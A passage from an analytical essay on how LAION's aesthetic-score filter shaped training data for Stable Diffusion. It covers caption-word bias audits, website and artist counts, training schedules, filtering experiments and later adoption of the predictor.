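| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

Each subset contains all the smaller ones, so subtracting one subset's size from another's gives the number of images that scored between their thresholds. About 588 million images scored between 5 and 6, which is 98% of the 5+ subset. Images that scored 6.5 or higher make up about a thousandth of that subset.

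Of the discarded images, about 1.17 billion scored below 4.5, and the other 600 million, about a third, scored between 4.5 and the cut-off of 5. A cut-off of 4.75 would have kept another 339 million images and enlarged the subset by more than half.

These totals don't show which kinds of image the filter kept or discarded. Researchers have studied this by searching the captions for certain words and by counting the websites that hosted the images. Both methods take little work because they need only LAION's lists of captions and web addresses, but they give only indirect evidence of what is in a picture.

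### Words in the captions

Taylor and colleagues searched the captions for words that refer to women, men, LGBTQ+ people, religions and ethnic groups. They wanted to know whether each word was more or less common in the 6.5+ subset than in the 4.5+ subset, which they measured with pointwise mutual information (PMI). For a single word, this is

$$\text{PMI} = \log\frac{\text{share of captions in 6.5+ that contain the word}}{\text{share of captions in 4.5+ that contain the word}}$$

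Suppose a filter keeps 1,000 of a million captions, and 20,000 of the million (2%) contain the word "harbor". If the filter's selection were unrelated to the word, about 20 of the 1,000 kept captions would contain it. If 80 do, the word is four times as common as expected, and its PMI is 2 (using base-2 logarithms). If only 10 do, it is half as common as expected, and its PMI is −1. A PMI of 0 means the filter did not change how common the word is.

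"Woman" or "women" had the highest PMI of all the search terms, while words for men and for LGBTQ+ people were less common in the 6.5+ subset than expected. Captions that mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely to be in the top subset, and those that mentioned Jews or Muslims were less likely. Words for Asian and African people were more strongly associated with the top subset than words for Latino, Caucasian or European people.

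The absolute numbers are small. "Woman" or "women" appears in 15,706 captions, more than any other search term, but that is only 2.5% of the 6.5+ subset. "White" appears in 9,617 captions and "Latino" (or a variant such as "Latina") in 26. "Gay" appears in 102, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in nine, "bisexual" in two and "non-binary" in none. One more image would have raised the count for "bisexual" by half, and the PMI for "non-binary" is undefined because zero has no logarithm.

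Small counts don't by themselves show that the filter removed much. The five LGBTQ+ terms appear in at most 133 captions in the 6.5+ subset, or about one in 4,700. Taylor and colleagues found that the terms were more common in the 4.5+ subset, so more than 250,000 captions there should contain them. Most of the drop to 133 happened because the 6.5+ subset is nearly 2,000 times smaller.

Some of the words are also poor guides to who is in the picture. "White" and "Latino" both have a PMI of −0.95, which makes them about half as common as expected if the logarithm has base 2, or about 39% if it is natural. The 9,617 captions imply that "white" appears in at least 35 million captions in the 4.5+ subset. Hardly any of these can be about race. Most are probably about white shirts, white kitchens and black-and-white photographs, so the low PMI may only mean that such pictures seldom get very high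 scores.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that captions often don't mention that a person is white because people treat whiteness as the default, which would make it hard to learn anything about white people from the word. The other terms have similar problems. "Christian" is also a first name and part of the name of a fashion house, and some of the 102 captions with "gay" could be about Gay Head, a clifftop in Massachusetts with a much-photographed lighthouse.

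The words for religions and continents may also indicate places more than people. A caption with "Buddhist" or "Hindu" often belongs to a picture of a temple, and many captions with "African" are about elephants or sunsets. "Muslim" usually refers to a person, since someone captioning a building would write "mosque". If so, the predictor's bias toward landscapes and cityscapes could produce much of this pattern without any bias between religions or ethnic groups.

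In LAION's data, a picture's subject is related to where it comes from. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) uses captions to estimate the origins of pictures in Re-LAION2B-en, a later release of the English part of LAION-5B. It estimates that 83% of kitchen pictures come from North America or Europe and 1.7% from Africa. For beaches, the figures are 69% and 4.7%. A filter that keeps a larger share of beach pictures than of kitchen pictures would therefore increase Africa's share of the total, even if it treated African and European beaches alike.

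### Does the filter favor women?

The result for women is harder to explain away, because the word is common and rarely means anything else. Many captions are sales text. Buschek and Thorp found that Shopify's sellers often write alt text for search engines, and a caption such as "women's running shoes" counts as a mention of women even if no one is in the picture. Captions for men's shoes would count as mentions of men in the same way, so sales text could explain the gap only if sellers photographed women's products more attractively than men's, or more often on a model.

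Another possibility is that people label women and men differently. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) studied LAION captions that mention one of 62 occupations. They found that captions gave the person's gender for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics and 30% of those of male mechanics. Among pictures of engineers, women made up 40% of those whose captions gave a gender and 10% of the rest. We therefore can't use the 15,706 captions to determine how many women the 6.5+ subset shows, or how that number compares with the number of men.

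Uneven labeling distorts the PMI less, because the PMI compares the same word in two subsets. If captions everywhere mentioned the gender of half the women and a quarter of the men, each word would miss the same proportion of people in both subsets, and the PMI would stay the same. It would change only if labeling habits differed between high-scoring and ordinary pictures, which is quite possible. Captions of painted portraits often include the word "woman", whereas captions of news photographs usually name the person.

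I expect the most serious objection from a defender of the predictor would be that "woman" may mark a type of picture.

Portrait and fashion photographers often work with female models, good lighting and a blurred background. If the predictor rewards that style, images with "woman" in the caption will score well even if a man in the same pose would get the same score. Researchers could separate the effect of style from that of gender by comparing images captioned "portrait of a woman" with those captioned "portrait of a man", or by doing the same with other phrases that describe one type of picture.

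Even if the gap disappeared in such a test, the filtered data would still contain relatively more captions about women. The explanation mainly affects whether "male gaze" is the right name for the bias.

### Websites, artists and celebrities

Taylor and colleagues found that each subset's 25 most common domains supplied about 36% of the images in the 4.5+ subset and 52% in the 6.5+ subset. Most domains on the 4.5+ list are online shops, stock image sites and web hosts. The 6.5+ list shares 13 of its domains with that list, and the other 12 are mainly sites where artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as Redbubble, DeviantArt, Flickr and 500px.

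The last of the 25 is robertharding.com, the site of a small nature photography agency. Taylor and colleagues think this may mean the predictor gives photographs higher scores, but one agency is weak evidence, especially since Redbubble and DeviantArt host a lot of drawings and digital art.

A copy of the 6.5+ subset on Hugging Face includes examples of these entries. One is captioned "Photograph Tuscan knolls by Marcin Sobas on 500px". Another caption belongs to a Pinterest collection of watercolors by Thierry Duval, and a third is a string of hashtags about a pig and a truck. None would have matched any of the words for groups of people.

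Simon Willison and Andy Baio's searchable copy of the 6+ subset covers far more images. In *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion* (2022), Willison sorts its 12,096,835 records by web address. These were the five most common:

| Web address | Images in 6+ | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest (i.pinimg.com) | 1,043,949 | 8.6% |
| Fine Art America (render.fineartamerica.com) | 601,106 | 5.0% |
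| 123RF (us.123rf.com) | 497,244 | 4.1% |
| Shopify (cdn.shopify.com) | 241,632 | 2.0% |
| SmugMug (photos.smugmug.com) | 225,582 | 1.9% |

Fine Art America sells prints and posters, 123RF sells stock images, and SmugMug hosts photographers' portfolios. WordPress blogs supplied about 819,000 images, but these were spread over several addresses, so no single address made the top five. About 47% of the images came from 100 domains.

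Pinterest's share must have grown after filtering. Buschek and Thorp counted nearly 155 million pairs from Pinterest in the whole of LAION-5B. Even if all of them had English captions, Pinterest would have supplied at most 6.5% of the images that LAION scored. Shopify's share shrank, but the size of the drop depends on the baseline. Buschek and Thorp give 2.4% for the whole of LAION-5B, and *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) gives more than 6% for the English part, though that figure may be a share of words instead of images. Depending on which figure is closer to Shopify's true share before filtering, it lost between a sixth and two thirds of that share.

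This gives the makers' account some support, since few people would want an image generator to learn mainly from product photographs. But product photographs can be sharp and well lit, and the sites that gained are ones where people save pictures they like or buy them for their walls. The change therefore also fits a preference for conventionally attractive pictures.

Counts by domain probably understate how much of the subset is the work of independent artists, because people copy pictures from one site to another. Pinterest in particular is full of copied pictures. Baio found 6,292 images hosted by ArtStation, a portfolio site for digital artists, and another 2,740 on other sites with "artstation" in the caption.

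Baio also searched the captions for more than 1,800 artists' names. Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages, came first with 9,268 images. Only three of the 25 most frequent artists were still alive. Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy artist whose name users often added to their prompts, appeared in 15 captions. These counts are consistent with Taylor and colleagues' finding about independent artists, because most people who upload their work to DeviantArt or Redbubble would not be on a list of well-known names.

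Among nearly 2,000 celebrities, Donald Trump had the most images, almost 11,000, followed by Charlize Theron with 9,576. Baio had the impression that many of the most frequent names were women's but did not count them. Neither he nor Willison compared these numbers with the unfiltered captions. Kinkade may come first because the predictor gives his cottages high scores, or because hundreds of websites sell prints of them.

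Baio noticed surprisingly little pornography. LAION had estimated that about 2.9% of the English-language images were unsafe, which would be around 350,000 in a subset of this size. Only 222 had the highest possible probability of being unsafe, and he rarely saw nudity among images with slightly lower values. He thought the aesthetic filter might have removed much of the pornography. This is plausible, given how few of WikiArt's nude paintings scored above 6.5, but LAION may have used a much looser definition of "unsafe" for its estimate.

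### What this evidence can show about a cut-off of 5

All of these studies covered only the very top of the ranking, while Stable Diffusion 1 used the 5+ subset. Baio (2022) points out in *Exploring 12 Million of the 2.3 Billion Images* that his 12 million images were only about 2% of that subset. Taylor and colleagues' 625,000 were about 0.1%. They chose a cutoff of 6.5 because computer vision researchers often use it to define high-quality images, so their audit is directly relevant to people who train on the 6.5+ subset but much less informative about Stable Diffusion.

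The caption audit also uses an unusual baseline, the 4.5+ subset, which already excludes 49% of the scored images. Those images make up about two thirds of everything that a cut-off of 5 removes. If the predictor gave very low scores to a certain kind of picture, most examples would be missing from both subsets, and the PMI could be close to zero.

The full set of English captions wasn't neutral either, because it had already passed through LAION's earlier CLIP filter. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) studied the same kind of filter on DataComp's CommonPool, another collection of web images. The filter was more likely to exclude data related to LGBTQ+ people, older women, younger men and non-Western countries, some of which were already rare before filtering. One of the cut-offs in the paper, 0.281, is almost the same as LAION's 0.28 for English, so LAION-5B may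 well have similar gaps. If so, LGBTQ+ people were already underrepresented in the data before the aesthetic filter was applied.

The 5+ subset contains a quarter of the scored images, so a cut-off of 5 can't have made any kind of picture more than about four times as common as before. For example, if 2% of the original captions mentioned women, at most 8% of the remaining ones could. At a cut-off of 6.5, the limit is nearly 4,000 times. There is no similar limit on loss, because a kind of picture that always scores below 5 would disappear completely.

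The differences are also likely to be smaller at 5 than at 6.5, since a higher cut-off amplifies small differences in average scores. But some may reverse direction. If images with "woman" in their captions include many glamorous portraits and many dull product photographs, they could be overrepresented above 6.5 and underrepresented above 5. The median scores of museum art are better evidence of what a cut-off of 5 removes.

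Counts from the 6+ subset also don't show how many of an artist's pictures were in the training data. The 5+ subset is 50 times as large, so Rutkowski's 15 captions would correspond to about 750 if his pictures scored like the average picture in the 5+ subset. There could be far fewer if they scored unusually well, or thousands if they scored badly.

Researchers could settle much of this without looking at the images. The records in the 4.5+ subset include the caption and the aesthetic score, so Taylor and colleagues could repeat their audit with a cut-off of 5 by changing one number. This would compare the images just above the cut-off with those just below it, but would still leave out everything that scored under 4.5.

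For the full comparison, they would need the unfiltered captions. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after researchers had found child sexual abuse images in it, but the English captions are available again in Re-LAION2B-en. For any word, the calculation is then

$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{\text{captions in 5+ that contain the word}}{\text{all English captions that contain the word}}$$

The overall pass rate is about 25%. If, for example, captions with "woman" passed 30% of the time and captions with "man" 22% of the time, the filter would have favored women at the cut-off that Stable Diffusion's developers used. The same calculation works for websites, artists and countries. Researchers would first have to remove the entries that LAION dropped from the new release from the older 5+ list, so that both counts cover the same images.

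The makers' account requires that the discarded pictures were mostly poor, but someone would have to look at the pictures to check this, because captions can't show it. A random sample of 2,400 images that scored below 5 would be enough to estimate the share of blurry photographs, product shots or abstract paintings to within about two percentage points. Many of the links no longer work, and pictures from shops may disappear sooner than pictures from museums, so the sample should come from an archived copy if one still exists.

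## Whether Stable Diffusion learned the filter's preferences

A biased filter changes a generator only if the generator trains on the filtered images long enough to learn the bias. The stage lengths in Stable Diffusion 1's model cards show that it spent most of its training on filtered images. But the developers changed several other things when they introduced the filter, so its effect is hard to isolate in the finished model.

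### The training schedule

The developers released Stable Diffusion 1 as four checkpoints, which are copies of the network from different points in training. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists the images and the number of steps used to train each one. The public release in August 2022 was v1-4, which continued from v1-2 rather than v1-3.

| Stage | Steps | Resolution | Images | Aesthetic score |
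|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1-1, first part | 237,000 | 256 pixels | English part of LAION-5B | Any |
| v1-1, second part | 194,000 | 512 pixels | 170 million large images from LAION-5B | Any |
| v1-2 | 515,000 | 512 pixels | English captions, at least 512 pixels a side, probably no watermark | Above 5 |
| v1-4 | 225,000 | 512 pixels | LAION-Aesthetics 5+ | 5 or higher |

The filtered stages account for 740,000 of the 1,171,000 training steps for v1-4, or 63%. They account for 79% of the steps at 512 pixels, the resolution of the finished model's pictures. The model card gives only one batch size, 2,048 images. If that applied at both resolutions, the network trained on about 1.5 billion filtered images and 0.9 billion others, counting repeats.

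An overview page on Hugging Face lists v1-4 twice, once with 195,000 steps instead of 225,000. The lower number looks like a copying error from the v1-3 entry, and using it would only reduce the filtered share to 62%. The v1-2 entry refers to the predictor only as "an improved aesthetics estimator", which is probably V2 or an early version of it, because Schuhmann called his repository "improved-aesthetic-predictor".

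The network trained on filtered images more often than on most others. In the first part of v1-1, it trained on about 485 million images from a pool of 2.32 billion, or at most about a fifth of them. The v1-2 stage alone used about 1.05 billion images from a pool of at most 600 million, so each came up nearly twice on average. If a rare style had 1,000 pictures in the English data, about 200 of them would have been used in the first part of v1-1. That number is at the low end of the range in which Verma, Rassin and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion starts to imitate a style.

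The schedule also limits how much the filter could change the overall mix. Suppose that a kind of picture passes the cut-off at $r$ times the average rate of 25%. If we ignore the filters for size and watermarks, the filter multiplies that kind's share of everything the network saw by

$$0.37 + 0.63\,r$$

A kind of picture that never passed the filter would keep 37% of its original share, all from the early stages. A kind that always passed ($r = 4$) would have almost 2.9 times its original share.

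Surprisingly, the filter may have given abstract paintings more weight relative to web images in general, but less relative to landscapes. Slightly less than half of WikiArt's abstract paintings would pass a cut-off of 5, compared with a quarter of web images, so $r$ is almost 2 and the share of such paintings would rise by up to 63%. If 90% of landscapes passed, their share would rise by about 160%. However, WikiArt contains established artists' work, and a typical abstract print in an online shop may score lower.

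These figures count every step equally, but the last images a network trains on can have an outsized effect on its style. *Alchemist* (Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues, 2025), a study from the technology company Yandex, took Stable Diffusion 1.5, a later checkpoint, and trained it further on just 3,350 carefully selected images. This fine-tuning took 5,000 steps of 80 images each, so the network saw 400,000 images, counting repeats, or about one for every 6,000 that v1-4 saw in training. Expert judges still preferred the look of the tuned model's pictures in 64% of comparisons with the untuned model's, and found them more complex in 78%.

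All of Stable Diffusion's aesthetically filtered training came at the end, so the 63% figure may understate its influence on what the model draws by default. The filtered training could have had less influence on what the model can draw on request. In the Yandex study, fine-tuning did not significantly change how well pictures matched their prompts for most of the five models tested.

### Comparing the checkpoints

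Anyone can download v1-1 and v1-2, give them the same prompts, and compare the results. This falls short of a proper experiment because the filter wasn't the only difference between them. The training data for v1-2 also had a limit on watermarks and a minimum image size of 512 pixels instead of 1,024. The second part of v1-1's training used images from LAION-5B as a whole, apparently including those with captions in other languages, whereas v1-2 returned to English captions only. v1-2 also trained for 515,000 more steps, which more than doubled the total.

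Any of these changes could affect the model's pictures. Longer training alone should make objects more coherent, which people may well find more attractive. The overview on Hugging Face describes the filter but gives longer training as the reason later checkpoints are usually better. CompVis tested the checkpoints on 10,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and reports that they improved, but this test can't separate the causes. Comparing v1-2 with v1-4 doesn't isolate the filter's effect either, because both were trained on filtered images.

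Comparing the v1-1 and v1-2 checkpoints could still provide some evidence. If they produce much the same subjects and styles, the aesthetic filter probably had little visible effect, unless another change cancelled it out. A watermark filter should make stock-photo watermarks rarer, but there is no obvious reason for it to replace plain objects with sunlit streets. A shift towards subjects that the predictor scores highly would therefore suggest, but not prove, that the aesthetic filter had an effect.

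Taylor and colleagues didn't test any generators, so their claims about trained models are inferences from the data. For example, they suggest that filtering with the predictor may make image generators even worse at drawing Native American or Persian art, which earlier studies had found they draw badly. This is plausible, but the models could also draw such art badly because the web has few well-captioned examples of it.

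### Other sources of a default look

Even without an aesthetic filter, Stable Diffusion would have had a recognizable style. A generator learns from images people put online, which aren't a random sample of the world. People photograph sunsets more often than drains and share their better photographs. The developers also removed no duplicates beyond those LAION had already removed, so a popular print that appears on hundreds of websites could be in the training data hundreds of times.

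The language of the captions also affected the model's output. The CompVis card warns that white and western cultures are "often set as the default" and links this to the English captions. The aesthetic filter could have added to this bias, but the English-only data would have caused some of it without the filter.

*On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) tested the effect of captions by training the network from Stable Diffusion 2 twice on the same 250 million images, once with the original captions and once with machine-written captions mixed in. The new captions raised the average score on ImageReward, a model of people's preferences, from 0.345 to 0.524. People who saw only the two models' pictures might easily have attributed the improvement to better training images.

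Stable Diffusion 1 encodes prompts with the text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, which its developers left unchanged during training. The predictor uses the image encoder of the same model. CLIP had already learned to associate phrases like "outstanding picture" with the kinds of photograph that contest voters liked. A user who types "beautiful" may therefore get a conventionally attractive picture whether or not anyone filtered the training images.

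Guidance is another source. To make a picture fit its prompt more closely, the program has the network predict the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt $y$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. It then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + g\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, y) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\right]$$

A guidance scale of $g = 1$ gives the ordinary prediction. The model card's example uses 7.5, which multiplies the prompt's effect on the prediction by 7.5. Strong guidance tends to make pictures more vivid and less varied. Startsev and colleagues found that ImageReward favors higher guidance scales, and they warn that very high scales produce overexposed pictures.

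Guidance may also interact with the filter. The developers left out 10% of the captions during the v1-4 stage to teach the network to predict noise without a prompt. The card doesn't mention this for v1-1 or v1-2, so v1-4 seems to have learned it entirely from filtered images, about 46 million counting repeats. The filter could have changed both predictions in the formula, and it isn't obvious whether guidance would then strengthen or weaken the filter's effect.

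Finally, users shape the pictures that other people see. The sample prompt on the model's download page describes an astronaut in a jungle and includes the words "detailed, 8k". People who add words like these get a more polished picture, and they tend to share only the results they like. A collection of Stable Diffusion pictures from the web is therefore a poor guide to what the model produces by default.

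### Experiments with filtered training data

A better approach is to train the same network on filtered and unfiltered images and compare the results. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* does this with a billion web images and a filtered subset of 250 million, about the same share that LAION's cut-off of 5 kept. The filters removed images with low aesthetic scores, along with duplicates, small images and unsafe content.

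The average aesthetic score was 5.00 for the unfiltered training images and 5.33 for the filtered ones. The pictures that the two models generated averaged 5.07 and 5.20, respectively. Filtering therefore raised the average score of the training images by 0.33 points and that of the generated pictures by 0.13, or about 40% as much. This percentage is only a rough comparison, because the test prompts may not have covered the same subjects as the training captions.

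Judging pictures by the kind of score that helped select the training data can mislead. If a filter favored pictures of horses, a model trained on the filtered data would draw more horses, and its pictures would score higher by the filter's standard. The higher score is reasonable evidence that the generator picked up something from the filtered data, but not that people would prefer the new pictures. It also doesn't show which features changed, since sharper pictures and a shift towards landscapes could both raise it.

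The filter also removed a lot of variety from the captions. The number of different nouns fell from 3.9 million to 1.2 million, although the average caption had about as many nouns as before. Some of this loss would happen in any smaller sample, because rare words disappear first. The paper has no random subset of 250 million images for comparison. The filtered model followed prompts about as well as the unfiltered one, but a general test may contain few prompts about rare things.

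*LACON* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) varied the strictness of the filter. It trained the same 1.6-billion-parameter generator on subsets of different sizes from a pool of 110 million images, with the same number of steps each time. GenEval and DPG test whether pictures match their prompts. FID measures how much the generated pictures as a whole differ from a reference set, so lower is better.

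| Images kept | Minimum aesthetic score | GenEval | DPG | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 58.3 | 73.4 | 14.0 |
| 30% | 4 | 62.1 | 73.6 | 13.7 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 64.5 | 74.5 | 13.4 |
| 65% | 3 | 68.0 | 76.1 | 13.1 |
| 80% | 3 | 67.5 | 75.8 | 13.5 |
| 100% | None | 67.0 | 75.4 | 13.5 |

The mildest filters did slightly better than no filter, and the strictest did clearly worse. This fits the makers' idea that some images are not worth learning from, but only if the filter removes a minority of the images. The unfiltered model tended to produce flaws such as watermarks and blank borders. The strictest filter had the worst FID, even though the reference set consists of Midjourney pictures, which are usually very polished.

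However, we can't tell from these numbers whether Stable Diffusion's cut-off was too strict. Liang and colleagues used a newer predictor, v2.5, and a score of 5 from it may not mean the same as a 5 from LAION's. They also filtered for watermarks, sharpness, brightness and the amount of information in an image. The 65% and 80% subsets have the same minimum aesthetic score, so the difference between the models trained on them must come from the other filters or from chance.

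The 5% subset may also have hurt the model because it was small and its images were repeated often, regardless of how they were chosen. With 150,000 steps and a batch size of 2,048, each image in the subset came up about 56 times, compared with fewer than three times for each image in the full set. Repetition was much less of a concern for Stable Diffusion, whose 5+ subset had 600 million images.

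Liang and colleagues also show examples of rare subjects that their best filtered model, trained on 65% of the images, drew poorly, including a morpho butterfly, mineral terraces, and a wolf with a camel. The model they compared it with drew these better, but it had trained on all the images and also received each image's quality scores as an input. The improvement could come from the additional images, the scores, or both, and a few hand-picked examples don't show how common the problem is.

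A filter can damage one ability while barely affecting the others. The best example comes from a filter that didn't use an aesthetic score. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company MOSI and its partner universities, describes two small generators trained for 1.6 million steps each. One used 1.18 billion images from Re-LAION, and the other used the 43% of them that passed rules about size, shape, brightness, saturation, watermarks, information content and how natural the image looked.

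On OneIG, a benchmark that covers several abilities, the score fell from 0.436 to 0.348 with filtering. The score for drawing text, one of its five parts, fell from 0.524 to 0.118. Elsewhere in the report, the OneIG score is the plain average of the five parts. If that holds here, text accounts for about 92% of the drop, and the other four parts fell by less than 0.01 on average. The report doesn't specify which rule caused the drop, but a page of black text on white paper is very bright and has little variation, so it could easily fail two of them.

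None of these rules appears to target text, just as LAION's predictor has no rule against museum objects. An average over many prompts could easily have hidden the loss, since the two models scored almost the same on DPG, at 82.42 and 82.41. The filtered model did worse on a measure of overall resemblance to LAION images, but the report warns that this measure may be unfair when two models have trained on different data.

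We can't attribute Stable Diffusion 1's well-known inability to write legible words to the aesthetic filter, because the model's developers also compressed images in a way that loses fine detail, and its text encoder may not represent spelling well. But the MOSS result suggests looking for a specific ability that gets much worse when developers add the filter.

### Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring images

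The Yandex study is the only one of these experiments that definitely used LAION's own predictor. Startsev and colleagues tuned five Stable Diffusion models on Yandex's Alchemist dataset, and also tuned the same five on 3,350 large images with aesthetic scores of at least 6.5. Three experts then compared pictures for each of 500 prompts.

The experts preferred the look of the Alchemist-tuned pictures in 56% to 60% of comparisons with the LAION-tuned ones, depending on the model, and judged the Alchemist-tuned pictures more complex in 72% to 78%. Tuning on all 31,000 LAION images that were large enough did not eliminate the difference. This suggests that images chosen by LAION's predictor are not the best material for final fine-tuning. It doesn't show that they are bad material, because Alchemist was selected through a long process from about 10 billion images.

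The experts never compared the LAION-tuned models with the untuned ones, but we can make a rough estimate. Suppose that each model has a fixed strength, as in chess ratings, and that the odds of winning depend only on the ratio of two strengths. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, Alchemist won 64% of the time against the untuned model and 60% against the LAION-tuned one. The odds of the LAION-tuned model beating the untuned one would then be

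$$\frac{0.64/0.36}{0.60/0.40} \approx 1.19$$

This is a win rate of about 54%, which could be due to chance with 500 prompts. Calculated the same way, the win rate is about 64% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and about 49% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Fine-tuning on high-scoring images may therefore have helped one of the older models and done little for the newer one.

Scores from ImageReward, a model of people's preferences, were more favorable. Tuning on LAION's images raised the average score for four of the five models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, which rose from 0.02 to 0.32. But models of people's preferences often reward the same conventional prettiness as LAION's predictor, so they are not a very independent check. The study also has no model tuned on 3,350 random images of the same size, so some of the gain could come from training on large images or from fine-tuning itself. The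 Alchemist images also had newly written captions, while the LAION images may have kept their alt text.

Another comparison in the study shows how an aesthetic filter can narrow a model's range. The researchers built a third dataset of the same size using strict cut-offs from other aesthetic and quality predictors. Models tuned on it followed their prompts much less well, losing to the Alchemist-tuned models on this criterion in 78% to 94% of comparisons. The researchers think the strict cut-offs had biased the dataset's content. The LAION-tuned models followed prompts about as well as the Alchemist-tuned ones. At an earlier stage of building Alchemist, the researchers had chosen a quality cut-off partly to avoid too many images of architecture and interiors.

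Together, these experiments make it likely that the filter affected Stable Diffusion 1, because generators clearly respond to which images their developers select. But none of them isolates the effect of LAION's predictor on the model, so we can't tell how large it was or whether different raters would have produced a different effect.

### An experiment that would settle it

The simplest version would start from v1-1, the last checkpoint before the aesthetic filter. Researchers would take images from Re-LAION that meet v1-2's requirements for size and watermarks, then continue the training in at least three ways:

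- on a random quarter of the images
- on the quarter with the highest scores from LAION's predictor
- on the quarter with the highest scores from a predictor of the same design, fitted to ratings from other people

Everything else should stay the same, including the captions, the number of steps and the text encoder. Each filter should keep a fixed share of the images rather than use a cut-off of 5, because another group of raters might be more generous. The new raters should also score the same images as the old ones. Otherwise, a difference between two models could come from the rated images instead of the raters' taste. Ideally, the researchers would recruit several groups and repeat each training run to see how much the results vary by chance.

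Comparing the random and LAION-filtered models would show the filter's effect, and comparing the two filtered models would show how much it mattered whose ratings LAION used. If all three models produced similar pictures, the other sources of a default look would be enough to explain Stable Diffusion's style. If the two filtered models resembled each other but not the random one, the makers' account would look much stronger, because different raters would have led to the same result. The critics' account requires the two filtered models to differ in ways that match their raters' preferences.

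A fourth model could test the realism view. Its training data would be filtered to remove only blurred, damaged or very small images, without using ratings of how much people like them. If its pictures resembled those of the LAION-filtered model, technical quality would explain most of the effect. A shift towards landscapes and portraits in the LAION-filtered model alone would suggest that the raters' taste had influenced it.

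The prompts should include open ones, like "a picture of a street", and specific ones, like requests for a cubist portrait or a Persian miniature. Open prompts test the model's defaults, and specific ones test whether it has lost an ability. People from several backgrounds should judge the pictures without knowing which model made them, and others should count the subjects and styles. An aesthetic score can show whether the filter's preference carried over, but the researchers shouldn't use it to decide which model is better. They should also repeat the test with weak and strong guidance.

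The full experiment would be expensive. CompVis estimates that training Stable Diffusion 1 took 150,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, so training three versions of its later stages could take up to 450,000. A smaller test is realistic. Liang and colleagues trained their six versions on 32 of these processors at a time, and the MOSS engineers used lower-resolution images to reduce computing.

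Once researchers had ratings from another group, they could fit the second predictor in minutes and check how many of the same images it selects before training any generator. If the two filters agreed on 95% of the images, LAION's choice of raters could hardly have affected Stable Diffusion much. If they agreed on only 60%, the full experiment would be worth paying for.

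## Where the predictor went after the first Stable Diffusion

The predictor could influence later generators in three ways. Developers can start from Stable Diffusion 1's weights, which already reflect training on filtered images. They can run the predictor on new images and discard those with low scores. They can also use the scores to compare finished models, which may influence which model they keep. There are documented cases of all three, mostly from academic projects and companies that release their models openly.

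### Stable Diffusion 2 and the 6.5+ subset

Anyone can download Stable Diffusion 1 and continue training it, and the new model will keep much of what the old one learned. Yandex's researchers did this in 2025 when they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on their Alchemist images. Models made this way inherit the effects of the filter, even if the people training them don't know about it.

Stable Diffusion 2's developers again filtered training images by aesthetic score. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* describes training the model from scratch on part of LAION-5B, selected by a safety classifier and an aesthetic score. Hugging Face's *coreml stable diffusion 2 1 base*, a page for a version of the model that runs on Apple devices, reproduces the training details and gives the aesthetic-score cut-off as 4.5.

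This cut-off is much milder than the 5 used for Stable Diffusion 1. It keeps about half of the English images instead of a quarter, so it can at most roughly double any kind of picture's share of the images. In the museum scores from Taylor and colleagues, the median is below 5 in most departments but below 4.5 in only two, Ancient West Asian Art and Greek and Roman Art. Most of the museum's images of Islamic art would have passed, and so would most of WikiArt's abstract paintings.

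However, Stable Diffusion 1 started training on images with any score, while version 2 used filtered images from the start. Any kind of picture that always scores below 4.5 would have been missing from version 2's training. The milder cut-off could therefore do less damage to most kinds of picture but more to the few that the predictor rates lowest.

The safety filter makes it hard to compare versions 1 and 2.0 by their pictures. If their pictures of people differ, the filter could easily be the reason. For version 2.0, Stability AI kept only images whose estimated probability of being unsafe was below 0.1. It then trained version 2.1 from 2.0's weights with the limit raised to 0.98, on what the page calls the same dataset. Stability AI thus relaxed the safety filter but apparently kept the aesthetic cut-off.

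Researchers also make heavy use of the 6.5+ subset, which is small enough for a university lab. According to Taylor and colleagues, they use it to fine-tune generators, test new training methods and build further datasets. One example is the 2023 work on latent consistency models, which make a picture in a few steps instead of dozens. Other projects that Taylor and colleagues cite smooth out or shrink existing generators. If the generator comes from the Stable Diffusion 1 family, the predictor can influence the result twice, through the inherited weights and through the new training images.

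### Running the predictor on new images

LAION's subsets contain only images from LAION-5B, but the predictor can score any image. Taylor and colleagues cite PixArt-Σ, a 2024 image generator, as a case where developers used the predictor to curate an internal company dataset.

Video developers adopted the predictor early. *Swap Attention in Spatiotemporal Diffusions for Text-to-Video Generation* (2023) describes scoring the frames of a large video collection with V2 and removing the videos that scored below 4. This cut-off removed only 9.37% of the videos, so it was much closer than Stable Diffusion 1's to Katherine Crowson's idea of discarding obviously poor images.

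Even this filter affected some people's videos more than others. According to the paper, ordinary users had uploaded most of the videos that scored 4 or lower, while the typical video scored about 4.7 and had standard composition. A shaky phone recording may have poor camera work but still be one of the few recordings of an ordinary kitchen.

The same developers noticed that V2 "tends to give higher scores to artistic paintings rather than realistic scenes". Many of the videos that scored above 6.5 were still shots of paintings, which a separate filter removed because nothing in them moved. Three years later, Taylor and colleagues called the predictor a measure of photorealism. The two observations are compatible if the predictor scores realistic paintings even higher than footage of real places, which would fit the high scores of European paintings in the museum. But the developers' observation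 is another reason to doubt that "photorealism" is the right word.

The clearest recent case is *Wan* (2025), the technical report for Alibaba's video and image generators. It names LAION's "widely adopted" aesthetic classifier as a quick first check that removes low-quality images. The developers later sort their data into 100 clusters and take some from each, which should stop common kinds of picture from crowding out rare ones. But clustering can't restore images that the first check removed, so its benefit depends on how strict that check was.

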